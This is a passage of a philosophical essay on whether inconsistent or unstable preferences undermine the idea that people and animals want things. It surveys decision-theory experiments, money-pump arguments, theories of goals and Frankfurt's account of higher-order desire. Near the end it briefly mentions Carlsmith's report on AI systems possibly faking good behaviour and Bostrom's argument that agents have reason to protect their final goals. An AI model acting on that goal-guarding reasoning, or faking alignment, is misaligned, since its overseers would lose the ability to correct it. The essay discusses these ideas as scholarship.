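Tversky and Kahneman also made the options as close as they could. Both save 200 lives on average, so a person who cares only about the average number of deaths has no reason to favour either. The wording therefore affects a choice between nearly equal options, in a decision that hardly anyone has ever faced. The experiment gives no reason to think that people would let 400 die for certain instead of 100 if the options were described differently. It shows that many people have no settled ranking of sure and risky rescues, but it is not evidence against their preference for fewer deaths.

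### Prices, anchors and swapped photographs

How people rank two things can also depend on whether they are asked to choose between them or to price each one. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this with pairs of bets in 1971. In a typical pair, the safer bet gives 35 chances in 36 of winning $4, and otherwise loses $1. The riskier one gives 11 chances in 36 of winning $16, and otherwise loses $1.50. Each is worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

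The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that preference reversals came from poor experiments. They paid people real money and checked many other explanations, but in 1979 they reported that the reversals persisted. A likely reason is that people focus more on how much they could win when asked for a dollar value, and more on the chance of winning when asked to choose.

The price people will pay can also depend on numbers that have nothing to do with the goods. In an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price, considered whether they would pay that much for various goods, and then gave the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered about $16. Yet more than 95 per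 cent of the students priced the keyboard above a trackball, and a fine wine above an ordinary one.

These students ranked similar goods consistently, but their ranking of those goods against money was arbitrary. Offered a choice between the keyboard and $30, many students with high digits would presumably have taken the keyboard, while many with low digits would have taken the cash. The size of the effect is uncertain, since Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found only weak anchoring when they ran similar experiments in 2012.

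Choice blindness gives reason to doubt people's accounts of what they prefer. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Some praised features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The same group later repeated the experiment with jam and tea in a supermarket, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps, even between quite different flavours.

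These participants explained their choices unreliably, but they may still have had a preference before the swap. A woman may reliably choose blackcurrant jam and still not notice, a minute later, that someone has given her another flavour to talk about. The group has also found that people tend afterwards to prefer the face they falsely believe they chose, which is a bigger problem for the idea of a stable ranking.

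### Do people choose in circles?

The clearest violation of a single ranking is a circle, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Tversky looked for one in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), using five gambles. The first gave a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5, the second an 8 in 24 chance of winning $4.75, and so on to the fifth, which gave an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4. He showed the chances as slices of a disc, without numbers. Neighbouring slices looked almost the same, so people could be expected to go by the money and prefer the first gamble to the second, the second to the third, and so on. The difference in chances between the first and last gambles was plain, so people might go by the chances there and prefer the last.

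From eighteen students, Tversky selected eight who seemed inclined to choose this way, and each faced every pair twenty times. Several showed the circle in the majority of their choices. The priority heuristic would produce exactly this pattern, and Hayden and Niv cite such circles as evidence that people can choose without values.

But Tversky's students did not answer the same way every time, and someone's most frequent choices can form a circle even if their preferences are never circular at any one time. Suppose Marta's taste in fruit varies from day to day. From best to worst, she ranks the fruits apples, pears, plums on a third of days, pears, plums, apples on another third, and plums, apples, pears on the rest. Her ranking is consistent on any given day, but over a year she chooses apples over pears two-thirds of the time, and she chooses pears over plums and plums over apples just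 as often.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, used a test that allows for this. Any single ranking can include at most two of the three preferences that make up a circle. So however often a person's ranking changes,

P(apple over pear) + P(pear over plum) + P(plum over apple) ≤ 2.

Marta scores exactly 2 and passes. Someone who made each of the three circular choices nine times in ten would score 2.7, which no mixture of consistent rankings could produce. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered more than twenty studies of supposedly circular choice in people and animals, including Tversky's, and concluded that much of the data fits consistent rankings that vary from one occasion to another.

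Passing the test doesn't prove that someone's preferences are consistent. A man whose choices were circular in one direction on half of his days and in the opposite direction on the rest would choose each fruit in a pair half the time and score only 1.5. Michael Birnbaum has made a similar objection, that overall proportions can hide people whose choices are circular.

The defence also implies that Marta's preferences are unstable, because it treats them as consistent only by supposing that her ranking changes from day to day. Step 1 of the objection requires preferences that are both consistent and stable.

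### Orderly spending

Economists also test for contradictions in how people spend a budget. Suppose Idris has £12 for fruit each week. In the first week, apples cost £1 and pears £2, and he buys 2 apples and 5 pears. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and he buys 5 apples and 2 pears. He spends £12 each week, but could have bought the other week's basket for £9 and had £3 left for more fruit. If he always prefers more fruit to less, no single ranking of the baskets fits both purchases.

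Economists can also measure how bad such a contradiction is. Idris's contradiction disappears if we count a rejected basket as affordable only when it costs less than three-quarters of what he spent, so he scores 0.75. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) tested how consistently 1,182 Dutch adults made choices. Each person made 25 decisions about dividing a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that each was equally likely to be chosen. The average consistency score was 0.88 out of 1, well above what random choices would give. Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001) tested children's choices of snacks and juice and found that eleven-year-olds were about as consistent as university students.

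Capuchin monkeys show some of the same consistency. Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006) taught capuchins to trade metal tokens for food. When the experimenters cut the price of one food, the monkeys bought more of it, as people would. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even a monkey that spent its tokens at random would get more of a food when each token bought a bigger helping.

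The same capuchins also preferred one experimenter to another even though both gave them the same amount of apple on average. The first held out one piece and half the time added a second, while the other held out two pieces and half the time took one away. The monkeys went to the first about 70 per cent of the time. They seem to have judged what they got against what they had first seen, much as people in the disease experiment judged outcomes by whether they were described as lives saved or as deaths.

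### Over months and years

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) studied whether people's willingness to take risks is stable over time. They gave about 1,500 adults 39 measures of it and retested some of them six months later. The measures included games with real money, questions about how much risk people like to take, and reports of behaviour such as smoking or gambling. The risks people took in one game correlated weakly with those they took in another, and their behaviour in the games changed a good deal over the six months. Answers to the questions were much more stable and pointed to a lasting general attitude to risk.

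Dohmen and colleagues (2011) found that Germans' answers to a single question about their general willingness to take risks help to predict whether they hold shares, smoke or work for themselves. This link to behaviour suggests that people's picture of themselves is not the only thing that is stable.

Broad values are also fairly durable. Vecchione and colleagues (2016) followed young Italian adults for eight years. The participants' rankings among their peers in how much they cared about things such as security, tradition and helping others changed only moderately, even at an age when people leave home and start work.

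People's attitudes to risk can be stable even when their scores on games that measure them vary, if each score is noisy. Suppose people's scores on one sitting of a game correlate at only 0.3 with their scores on the next. If the noise is independent each time, their averages over ten sittings would correlate at about 0.81 with their averages over another ten. We may therefore learn little about how much risk someone likes from a single gamble, but a lot from their record over several years.

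### Built on the spot

Lichtenstein and Slovic drew a more radical conclusion from their experiments with bets. As Hayden and Niv report it, people construct a preference when they need one, from whatever the question brings to mind, rather than looking up a stored value. Nick Chater goes further in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), arguing that the brain improvises preferences and that the mind has no hidden depths where they could be stored.

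Random noise around a fixed ranking can't explain how people choose and price the bets. Noise should produce errors in both directions, but people who choose the riskier bet seldom put a higher price on the safer one. The errors mostly go one way, and the type of question determines which way. Anchors and wording also shift people's answers in predictable directions. On this point, the evidence favors the view that people construct their preferences.

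The view that people improvise their preferences explains consistency less well. If people improvised from nothing, they would have no reason to price the keyboard above the trackball again and again, or to keep the same attitude to risk for years. Hayden and Niv suggest that preferences look consistent when the process of deciding tends to reach the same result. But then something durable in the person must keep producing that result, and a defender of stable preferences could reasonably call it a preference.

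How stable a preference is probably depends on practice. People are usually reluctant to swap something they have just received for something equally good, but John List (2003) found little of this reluctance among experienced sports card dealers. Most of the striking preference reversals come from experiments involving bets, epidemics and goods that the participants had never had to price. People choose between tea and coffee far more often, and nobody has shown that their preferences between the two keep reversing.

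Step 2 is therefore true if it means that no single ranking fits all of a person's choices however the question is asked, but false if it means that people's choices follow no lasting order. Its claim about mammals in general is the least certain part, because the most dramatic evidence concerns wording, prices and explanations, which experimenters can't test on rats. The capuchins' response to the first thing they saw suggests that some inconsistency doesn't require language. But a monkey's exchange rate between grape and apple juice can be steady enough that researchers can measure it over hundreds of choices in a session and notice when a weak current makes the monkey depart from it.

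## Whether wanting requires consistent preferences

People's inconsistent choices show that they want nothing only if wanting requires a consistent, stable ranking, as step 1 of the objection claims. The main theories of desire don't clearly imply this, so defenders of step 1 need another argument. The obvious source is decision theory, which has a well-known theorem about consistent preferences and a well-known argument that an agent without them can lose money and get nothing in return.

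### The utility theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem in the 1940s. It uses four axioms about preferences between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes depend on chance.

- *Completeness.* For any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity.* If the agent likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as juice, then it likes tea at least as much as juice.
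- *Independence.* If the agent prefers one option to another, it still does after someone mixes the same chance of some third thing into both.
- *Continuity.* Suppose the agent ranks three options as best, middle and worst. It prefers a gamble between the best and the worst to the middle option if the chance of the worst is small enough, and prefers the middle option if that chance is large enough.

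An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility,

*p*₁*u*(*o*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*o*₂) + …,

where *p*₁ is the probability of outcome *o*₁, and so on.

Only the order of the utilities mattered when Ruth was ranking her trains and her car, but with lotteries the distances between them matter too. Suppose she is indifferent between a guaranteed 8.10 and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the 7.40 and a 30 per cent chance of driving. If driving has utility 0 and the 7.40 has utility 1, the 8.10 must have utility 0.7. She should then prefer the 8.10 to an even gamble between the 7.40 and the car, because the gamble's expected utility is only 0.5.

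The theorem shows how to represent Ruth's preferences, not how her brain produces them. Her brain need not contain the number 0.7 or multiply anything. We worked out the number from her preferences, so it can't also explain them. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) adds that the theorem doesn't mention exploitation, although writers on AI have often cited it as if it did.

The theorem also doesn't imply that an agent who breaks an axiom wants nothing. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes someone who prefers $1 million for sure to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing added to both options, so these preferences break independence. Another person prefers two candy bars to one but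 won't accept any risk of sudden death to get the second, which breaks continuity. They may both be making a mistake, but the first plainly wants money and the second plainly wants to live.

### Paying the dean

In Gustafsson's main example, set in a dean's office in 1955, a new recruit named Helen can have one of three contracts: full professor at $5,000 (A), associate professor at $5,500 (B) or assistant professor at $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time she gains a rank by giving up only $500. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is a lot to give up. Like Tversky's students choosing between gambles, she ignores a difference when it is small but decides by it when it is large.

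Helen starts with A, and the dean charges $20 for each swap.

| Swap | Why she agrees | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | $1,000 more salary | $20 |
| C for B | Higher rank for $500 less | $40 |
| B for A | Higher rank for $500 less | $60 |

She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again. Philosophers call this a *money pump*.

Helen can avoid paying $60 to end up back with A if she knows about the three offers in advance and the dean stops as soon as she refuses one. She can see that she would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would lead to that outcome. She would rather have C and be out only $20, so she stops after the first swap, with a contract she prefers to the one she had.

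Gustafsson therefore gives a version that works even on someone with perfect foresight. The dean announces three offers and says he will stop as soon as Helen accepts one.

1. Pay $20 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B, free of charge.
3. Swap A for C, free of charge.

If Helen refuses all three offers, she keeps A and pays nothing. But she reasons backwards from the last offer. She would accept it, because she prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave her with C, so she would accept it, because she prefers B to C. Refusing the first offer would then leave her with B, and she prefers A to B even if A costs her $20. So she pays $20 for a contract she already had. In a longer version, she pays more than $1,000,000. Someone who ranked A first, B second and C third would refuse every offer.

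### From exploitation to irrationality

The argument against circular preferences then runs as follows.

1. In some possible situation, an agent with circular preferences would knowingly pay for something it could have kept for free.
2. It is irrational to do that.
3. If certain preferences would force an agent to be irrational in any possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.
4. So circular preferences are irrational.

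Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that critics have disputed both whether agents with circular preferences can be exploited and whether being exploitable would make them irrational.

One reply to the first premise is that Helen could decide to refuse every offer and stick to her decision. Gustafsson answers that at the third offer she would be choosing A while preferring C. If she no longer preferred C, she would have escaped only by giving up her circular preferences, which is the argument's recommendation. She might instead hate the thought of paying a dean for nothing, and take B to avoid it. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about this for its own sake, but acknowledges that a purely formal theory would not restrict what people may care about. The restriction is hard to accept, because many people would take a slightly worse deal to avoid being taken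 advantage of, and it isn't obvious that they are making a mistake.

Under the third premise, it doesn't matter that Helen will probably never meet such a dean, because Gustafsson holds that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck. That may be a fair standard for rationality, but it doesn't help predict what animals are like. A squirrel with circular preferences among nuts may never meet anyone who exploits them, so the argument gives little reason to expect that natural selection has removed such preferences.

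### Gaps in a ranking

An agent's ranking can also have gaps. Suppose Clara must choose, as in Thornley's example, between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and she prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar pots would make her prefer that pot. But even with the extra dollar, she doesn't prefer the egg. Thornley and Gustafsson call this a *preferential gap*, and it violates completeness.

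Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, say that such preferences are everywhere in ordinary life. In 1962, the mathematician Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, in a passage quoted in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023). *Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) finds the axiom neither a compelling standard nor a plausible account of psychology.

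A brain can satisfy completeness without storing a ranking of every pair of options. Gustafsson compares this to a calculator, which can add any two numbers without having every sum in its memory. Clara needs only a way to rank two options when she compares them, so people who construct their preferences on the spot could still satisfy the axiom. Clara violates it because she has compared the egg with the album and still can't rank them.

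Gaps can cost money too. Suppose Clara owns the egg, and a dealer offers to trade her the album for it, then to give the egg back for the album plus a dollar. Her preferences allow both swaps, so she could end up with the egg and a dollar less, but they don't require her to accept both. Thornley suggests a policy of never taking an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Since she gave up the egg, she won't accept the egg minus a dollar. Refusing the second swap doesn't go against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Petersen (2023) turned this idea into a formal rule that protects agents with gaps from money pumps.

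Gustafsson objects to policies of this kind because they depend on past choices. Once Clara has given up the egg, it is a sunk cost, and only the options still open to her should matter. If Gustafsson is right, a dealer can force her to pay. Suppose the dealer makes up to four offers, stopping when she accepts one.

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
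4. Swap the egg for the album less $1.

At the fourth offer, Clara could accept or refuse. At the third, she should therefore take the album, since refusing might leave her with the album less $1 and can't get her anything she prefers to the album. At the second, she is choosing between the egg less $2 and the album, and could choose either. At the first, refusing might leave her with the egg less $2 and can't get her anything she prefers to the egg less $1, so she accepts and pays a dollar for an egg she already owned.

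Under Thornley's policy, Clara would never accept the second offer, because she had already refused the same thing for a dollar less. Nor would she accept the fourth, because she had already refused the album at no charge. She can therefore safely refuse to pay. The policy also never makes her choose something she likes less than the alternative, which makes Gustafsson's objection weaker. So agents can have gaps in their rankings without being exploitable.

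This also weakens the case for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, he argues that the money pump for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete. Ryan Doody (2019), in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, considers that money pump more serious than the one for completeness. The argument against Helen's circle doesn't depend on completeness, so Thornley's policy for gaps doesn't help her. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports that many decision theorists require only that it be possible to fill the gaps in an agent's preferences without contradiction, a standard Clara could meet but Helen couldn't.

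### Losing requires caring

Even if every money pump worked, the argument would not support step 1. Gustafsson's principle is that it is irrational to give up something you care about for what you could have kept anyway. The dean exploits Helen only because she would rather keep her $20. He wouldn't be exploiting Alexander's robot in this sense if he drained its battery a little at a time, because the robot has no preference for keeping its charge.

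The pump also relies on the circular preferences themselves. Helen pays because she prefers C to A, B to C and A to B. If these preferences weren't wants of any kind, it would be hard to explain why she keeps paying. An objector could answer that she is merely disposed to make these swaps and wants nothing, but then she hasn't lost anything she wanted to keep, and the argument no longer shows that anything is wrong with her. Money pumps may show how agents who already care about things should arrange their preferences, but they can't explain what caring is.

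The researcher Katja Grace has asked whether incoherent agents have any reason to become more coherent. Her example is someone who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. This person will swap $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1. An observer sees a loss of $1, but the person was content with both swaps. Grace asks why this person should become more coherent because of the lost dollar and ignore the judgments that led her to give it up. The person's preferences imply that she is indifferent between $1 and $2, and, through similar trades, between many other things. She could therefore defend becoming less coherent as easily as becoming more coherent. Grace wasn't sure that incoherence always spreads this far. She also noted that slightly incoherent people don't seem to be indifferent between everything, and that they seem to become more coherent over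 time.

One possible answer is that people are surer of some judgments than of others. Helen is probably much surer that she shouldn't pay $60 for nothing than that B is better than C. That gives her a reason to break the circle, but no reason to change one preference rather than another. Reversing her preference between A and B would put B at the top, reversing the one between B and C would put C at the top, and reversing the one between C and A would put A at the top. Since any of these changes would stop the dean, the argument doesn't determine which job she wants.

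### Goals that cover only part of life

If wanting doesn't require a complete ranking, a want might cover only a small part of what could happen. In *On Goal-Models*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2026) proposes replacing utility functions with *goal-models*, which represent how an agent wants the world to be, just as a world-model represents how the agent thinks it is. He describes goal-models as "local but deep" and utility functions as "global but shallow", because utility functions score every possible state of the world, usually by a few simple features such as how much people consume.

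An architect with a cathedral in mind, for example, may know in detail how its parts should fit together and which changes to a drawing would bring it closer to her ideal. But she may have no idea how to rate someone else's cathedral, or whether to prefer a 60 per cent chance of one imperfect design to a 40 per cent chance of another. The many gaps in her preferences don't make her want to build the cathedral any less.

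Ngo compares this to a rocket that keeps correcting its course towards a target without working out how bad it would be to miss in each direction. The comparison works best when an agent is already close to its goal. A school student who wants to run a major company can't steer towards that goal in this way, and has to choose between plans. Ngo suggests that people choose by steering at a higher level, to preserve an identity such as "I'm a good person". When a reader asked where these identities come from, the answer was that they fit earlier identities and ultimately come from what the brain once rewarded.

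Ngo describes his idea as inchoate and says he doesn't know what a world-model is. Wanting must also involve more than steering towards a target, since a torpedo does that without wanting anything. His proposal also leaves open how the architect should choose if her daughter needs an expensive operation and the money would have to come from the cathedral. She needs some way to decide, but she could follow a rule, keep a promise or think it over for a night. She doesn't need a ranking of every possible cathedral and operation.

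The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a related contrast in a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour. In a system with "clean" goal-directedness, the goal is separate from the machinery that pursues it, so one could replace the goal without changing the machinery. In a "messy" system, behaviour is directed by a mix of impulses, rules of thumb and desires that particular situations trigger. He suspects humans are somewhere in the middle. They can work out how to do unfamiliar tasks, but they also find themselves reaching into a cookie jar without having decided to.

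Carlsmith imagines two equally able men who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and plans to give his wages to animal charities, while Fred doesn't care about animals and enjoys the work. Fred will probably do it better, because Bob's horror will slow him down however hard he tries. Bob's compassion affects both what he wants and how well he can do things, so nobody could simply replace his goals with Fred's and leave his abilities unchanged. But Bob still wants to help animals, which is why he applies for the job.

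### One goal above all the others

The blogger nostalgebraist has criticised the stronger view that an intelligent agent has one fixed goal, which determines how it uses all its abilities. He argues that people aren't built like this, because their goals often change and they often welcome the change. Some people grow up eating meat and later give it up because they have come to care about animals. Believers who lose their faith can no longer aim to serve God. Mathematicians devote their lives to subjects they once hadn't heard of, and some people have children partly because they expect parenthood to change their values.

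In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that an agent normally has a reason to protect its final goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He grants that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those goals are. He also notes that an agent can have goals about its own goals, such as becoming more compassionate. Some of the parents nostalgebraist describes may have a lasting goal of this kind, but this is a less natural account of someone who loses his faith.

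One reader replied that bodily regulation looks much more like a fixed goal. People eat when they are hungry, work to buy food later, and build houses to keep out the cold, and it is very hard to talk them out of any of this. Another reader objected that martyrs and people who starve themselves to death put something else first. The first reader conceded the exceptions but maintained that the pursuit of bodily needs is much harder to disturb than most others. Long projects can also be very stable. A mathematician who became passionate about her subject at nineteen may still organise her days around it at seventy. So people have lasting goals, even if none is permanent or always comes first.

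None of this refutes the *orthogonality thesis*, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The thesis is about which agents are possible, and human brains are only one kind of agent. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, which presents the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, claims that at least one possible agent exists for each combination, and explicitly allows that some designs can't take some goals. Bob's brain may be a design that can't take Fred's goals, but a different design might. To refute the thesis, someone would have to show that no intelligent agent of any design could have certain goals. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on the Arbital page, thought this likely enough that 99 per cent confidence in the thesis was far too high. His doubts were about which goals very capable systems could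 have, so evidence that human goals are tangled or changeable has little bearing on them. The thesis doesn't support step 1 either, because even if an agent with a single fixed goal is possible, agents without one can still want things.

### How much order a want needs

Wanting seems to require some consistency. Suppose Asha's dog scratched at the door, ran away whenever it opened, ignored an open window nearby, and did something different every time he heard the lead. We would have no reason to say he wanted to go out. To want to go out, he has to do roughly what he expects will get him out, and keep doing it long enough to have a chance of succeeding. But he doesn't need a settled preference between a walk and dinner, and he doesn't have to still want to go out tomorrow.

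Step 1 is plausible if it requires only this much order, but then the inconsistencies used to support step 2 don't show that mammals lack wants. The rats that pressed a lever less once they disliked the pellets it delivered had this kind of order. So did most of the people who reversed their choices between bets, since they were trying to win money whichever bet they chose.

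## What the goals of an inconsistent agent could be

It is often harder to say what an inconsistent person wants than what someone choosing between bets wants. Joan is on a diet and hopes to become an astronaut. Every Friday a colleague brings cookies to the office, and Joan usually eats one and regrets it. If much of the objection is right, and no single ranking of outcomes explains what she does, she may have no goals, or only parts of her may have them. Alternatively, her goals may be the ones she endorses, or the ones she has committed herself to.

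### No goals at all

The best-known argument that Joan has no goals would apply even if she were consistent. Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argued that everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a theory, that it is probably false, and that neuroscience could eventually replace it. Philosophers call this theory *folk psychology*. One of its rough laws is that if someone desires an outcome, believes that some action would produce it, and can take that action, she will take it unless she has a conflicting desire or prefers another method. People rely on this law when they say that Joan takes flying lessons because she wants to be an astronaut.

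Churchland complains that folk psychology explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory, or how someone catches a ball on the run. He adds that it has barely improved since Sophocles, and that people have stopped applying it to things like the wind and the sea, which they once thought could be angry. His most serious complaint is that it doesn't fit with biology and neuroscience, which do fit with each other. He compares desires to the four spirits that alchemists used to explain the properties of metals. Chemists stopped believing in those spirits instead of finding out what they were made of.

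Joan might object that she can feel herself wanting the cookie. Churchland would answer that people interpret their inner states with whatever concepts they have learned, so she could be as mistaken as people who watched the night sky and thought they saw the heavens turning around the earth.

Churchland is right that introspection doesn't settle the matter, but his other complaints are weaker. A theory can leave a lot unexplained and still be true of what it explains, and he says folk psychology's failures only make it a real possibility that the theory is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* reports the reply that folk psychology has inspired fruitful research. The devaluation experiments, which tested rats for something like beliefs and desires, are a good example. Later studies of rats with brain damage provided the kind of link to neuroscience that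 Churchland said was missing.

Even if neuroscientists replace the theory, Joan may still have desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that physicists completely changed their theory of light without concluding that light didn't exist, whereas doctors who stopped explaining strange behaviour by demons concluded that demons didn't exist. It also discusses categories such as "weed", which is no use to botanists even though weeds exist. If Joan's desire for the cookie turned out to be several different brain processes, desire might be a category like "weed", in which case she would still want the cookie.

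Critics also say that eliminativists, as people who hold Churchland's view are called, contradict themselves, because someone who asserts that there are no beliefs or desires presumably believes it and wants others to know. Churchland replies that this objection assumes the theory in dispute. He borrows a parallel from the philosopher Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, people thought that a "vital spirit" made things alive. A believer could have argued that anyone who denied vital spirit must lack it, and so must be dead and unable to say anything meaningful. That would have been a bad argument, and the charge against eliminativists has the same form.

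The reply deals with the charge of contradiction, but a practical difficulty remains. One of Alexander's readers remarked that he had been pursuing a goal all along, to find out the truth about the robot, and that if humans fail some definition of having goals, we can easily discard the definition. Churchland could say that people will one day guide their inquiries with better concepts. But he only sketches what these might be, such as "solids" in four- or five-dimensional space, and nobody can yet use them to make everyday decisions like whether to eat a cookie.

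### Bargaining with Friday

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains conflicts like Joan's by the way rewards become more attractive as they get closer. According to Newall and Peacey (2026), in *It will be worth it, in the end*, he observed that animals, like humans, tend to prefer a larger, later reward while both rewards are some way off, but a smaller, sooner one when it is close. A simple formula with this result is

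value = *A* / (1 + *kD*),

where *A* is what the reward is worth when it arrives, *D* is the delay, and *k* measures impatience. Psychologists call this *hyperbolic discounting*, after the shape of the curve.

Suppose the cookie is worth 4 to Joan when she eats it, and hitting her target at Monday's weigh-in is worth 10. She can't have both. The weigh-in comes three days after the cookie, and *k* is 1 per day.

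| When Joan considers it | Cookie | Weigh-in | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week before the cookie | 4/8 = 0.5 | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 | Weigh-in |
| The day before | 4/2 = 2 | 10/5 = 2 | Neither |
| When the cookie arrives | 4/1 = 4 | 10/4 = 2.5 | Cookie |

Her choice would never reverse if each day's delay reduced value by the same proportion. For example, if value fell by a fifth per day, the weigh-in would be worth 10 × 0.8³, or about 5.1, when the cookie was worth 4, and it would also be worth more than the cookie at any earlier time.

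Ainslie sees the will as bargaining among interests that compete but also partly cooperate, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Breakdown of Will*. Joan's interest in the weigh-in prevails until Thursday, and her interest in the cookie prevails on Friday. She can protect the earlier interest by acting before Friday, for example by asking her colleague on Wednesday to keep the plate away from her desk.

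Ainslie thinks willpower mostly depends instead on people treating each choice as a test case for what their future selves will do (*Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction*). If Joan thinks eating this cookie means eating one every Friday, she is choosing between two series of rewards. When the first cookie arrives, nine weekly cookies are together worth about 5.44 to her, and the nine weigh-ins that follow them are worth about 5.51. She refuses the cookie, although she would eat it if she considered this Friday alone. The bargain is fragile because she may find a reason why today doesn't count, such as a birthday.

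Her choice also depends on what she expects of herself. If she is sure she will give in next week, refusing today improves only one weigh-in, so she eats the cookie. The same rewards can thus lead to either choice. Ainslie accepts this in *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, where he says his theory doesn't let us predict a unique preference from a person's incentives.

Newall and Peacey doubt that hyperbolic discounting explains Joan's problem, since many laboratory results don't fit that model. They propose that people discount future rewards consistently but have to imagine them first, and imagine only so far ahead. If Joan thinks no further than Sunday, the weigh-in doesn't affect her choice. They cite a study in which people completed a story about a man thinking about his future. Heroin addicts' stories extended nine days ahead on average, compared with 4.7 years for similar people without an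 addiction. Newall and Peacey say their theory still needs testing. If they are right, Joan may not have rival interests and may simply not have thought her choice through.

### Do the parts want anything?

If we divide Joan into one interest that always favours the cookie and another that always favours the weigh-in, each is consistent only because we separated them by what they favour. We could do the same for any agent. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, after someone has fitted the colour-inverting lens, an adviser tells the robot that it contains two agents, one against blue and one against yellow, and that they could agree to take turns. But one short program does all the shooting. Positing a new part for each awkward choice is as easy as positing a new preference, and Alexander's charge of overfitting applies to both.

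Ainslie's theory partly avoids this charge, because a single curve predicts when Joan will switch. But this means that the interests add little to the prediction. Ainslie also doesn't treat them as separate organs. He says that self-control requires no special faculty of will and no brain centres with incompatible goals.

The interests also meet other criteria of wanting no better than Joan does. A want should combine with beliefs to produce action, and the interest in the cookie uses Joan's beliefs, memory and hands. Joan would walk to the kitchen if her colleague moved the plate there, but she would stay at her desk if she learned that the cookies were salt dough. It seems more accurate to say that Joan wants the cookie on Friday than that a part of her does. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* points out that combining many choices into one series involves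 metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Striking the bargain requires considering both sets of rewards at once, which a part that cared only about cookies couldn't do.

Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, comes close to treating goals as belonging to the whole person. He suggests a goal is an objective that survives temporary preferences, and that we should call addictive rewards "hijackers" when the preferences they produce are only temporary. On this view, the weigh-in is Joan's goal and the cookie isn't. But if she wanted cookies just as much a week ahead, cookies would count as one of her goals too. Ainslie accepts a similar result for addiction. He thinks we could distinguish a stable addiction from an ordinary goal only by its eventual harm to evolutionary fitness.

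### Wanting to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that what matters is the agent's attitude to her own desires, whether or not they last. Joan's desire for the cookie is a *first-order* desire. She also has a *second-order* desire to be free of the first one, or at least not to act on it. Frankfurt was mainly interested in desires about which desire should move one to act. He imagined a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for their drug, to understand them better, but has no wish for the craving to make him take it.

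Frankfurt compared addicts with equally strong cravings. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. When he takes the drug, he can say that a force other than his own moved him. The willing addict is happy to be addicted and would try to renew his craving if it faded. A third addict, whom Frankfurt called a *wanton*, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt also counted very young children and all non-human animals with desires as wantons.

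On Fridays, Joan resembles the unwilling addict. Becoming an astronaut is her own goal in a way that eating cookies isn't, because she wants that ambition to guide what she does. Frankfurt accepts that she also wants the cookie. With his account, we can tell which of her wants she identifies with even if they form no consistent ranking.

The philosopher Gary Watson asked in 1975 why second-order desires should have this authority, since they are only more desires. Joan may have picked up her wish to be indifferent to cookies from a magazine, and she may also wish that she cared less about her weight. If this third-order desire overrides the second-order one, a fourth-order desire might override the third. Frankfurt had said that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with one desire. Watson found this arbitrary, because if Joan can decide to stop at the second level, it is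 hard to see why she couldn't have stopped at the first.

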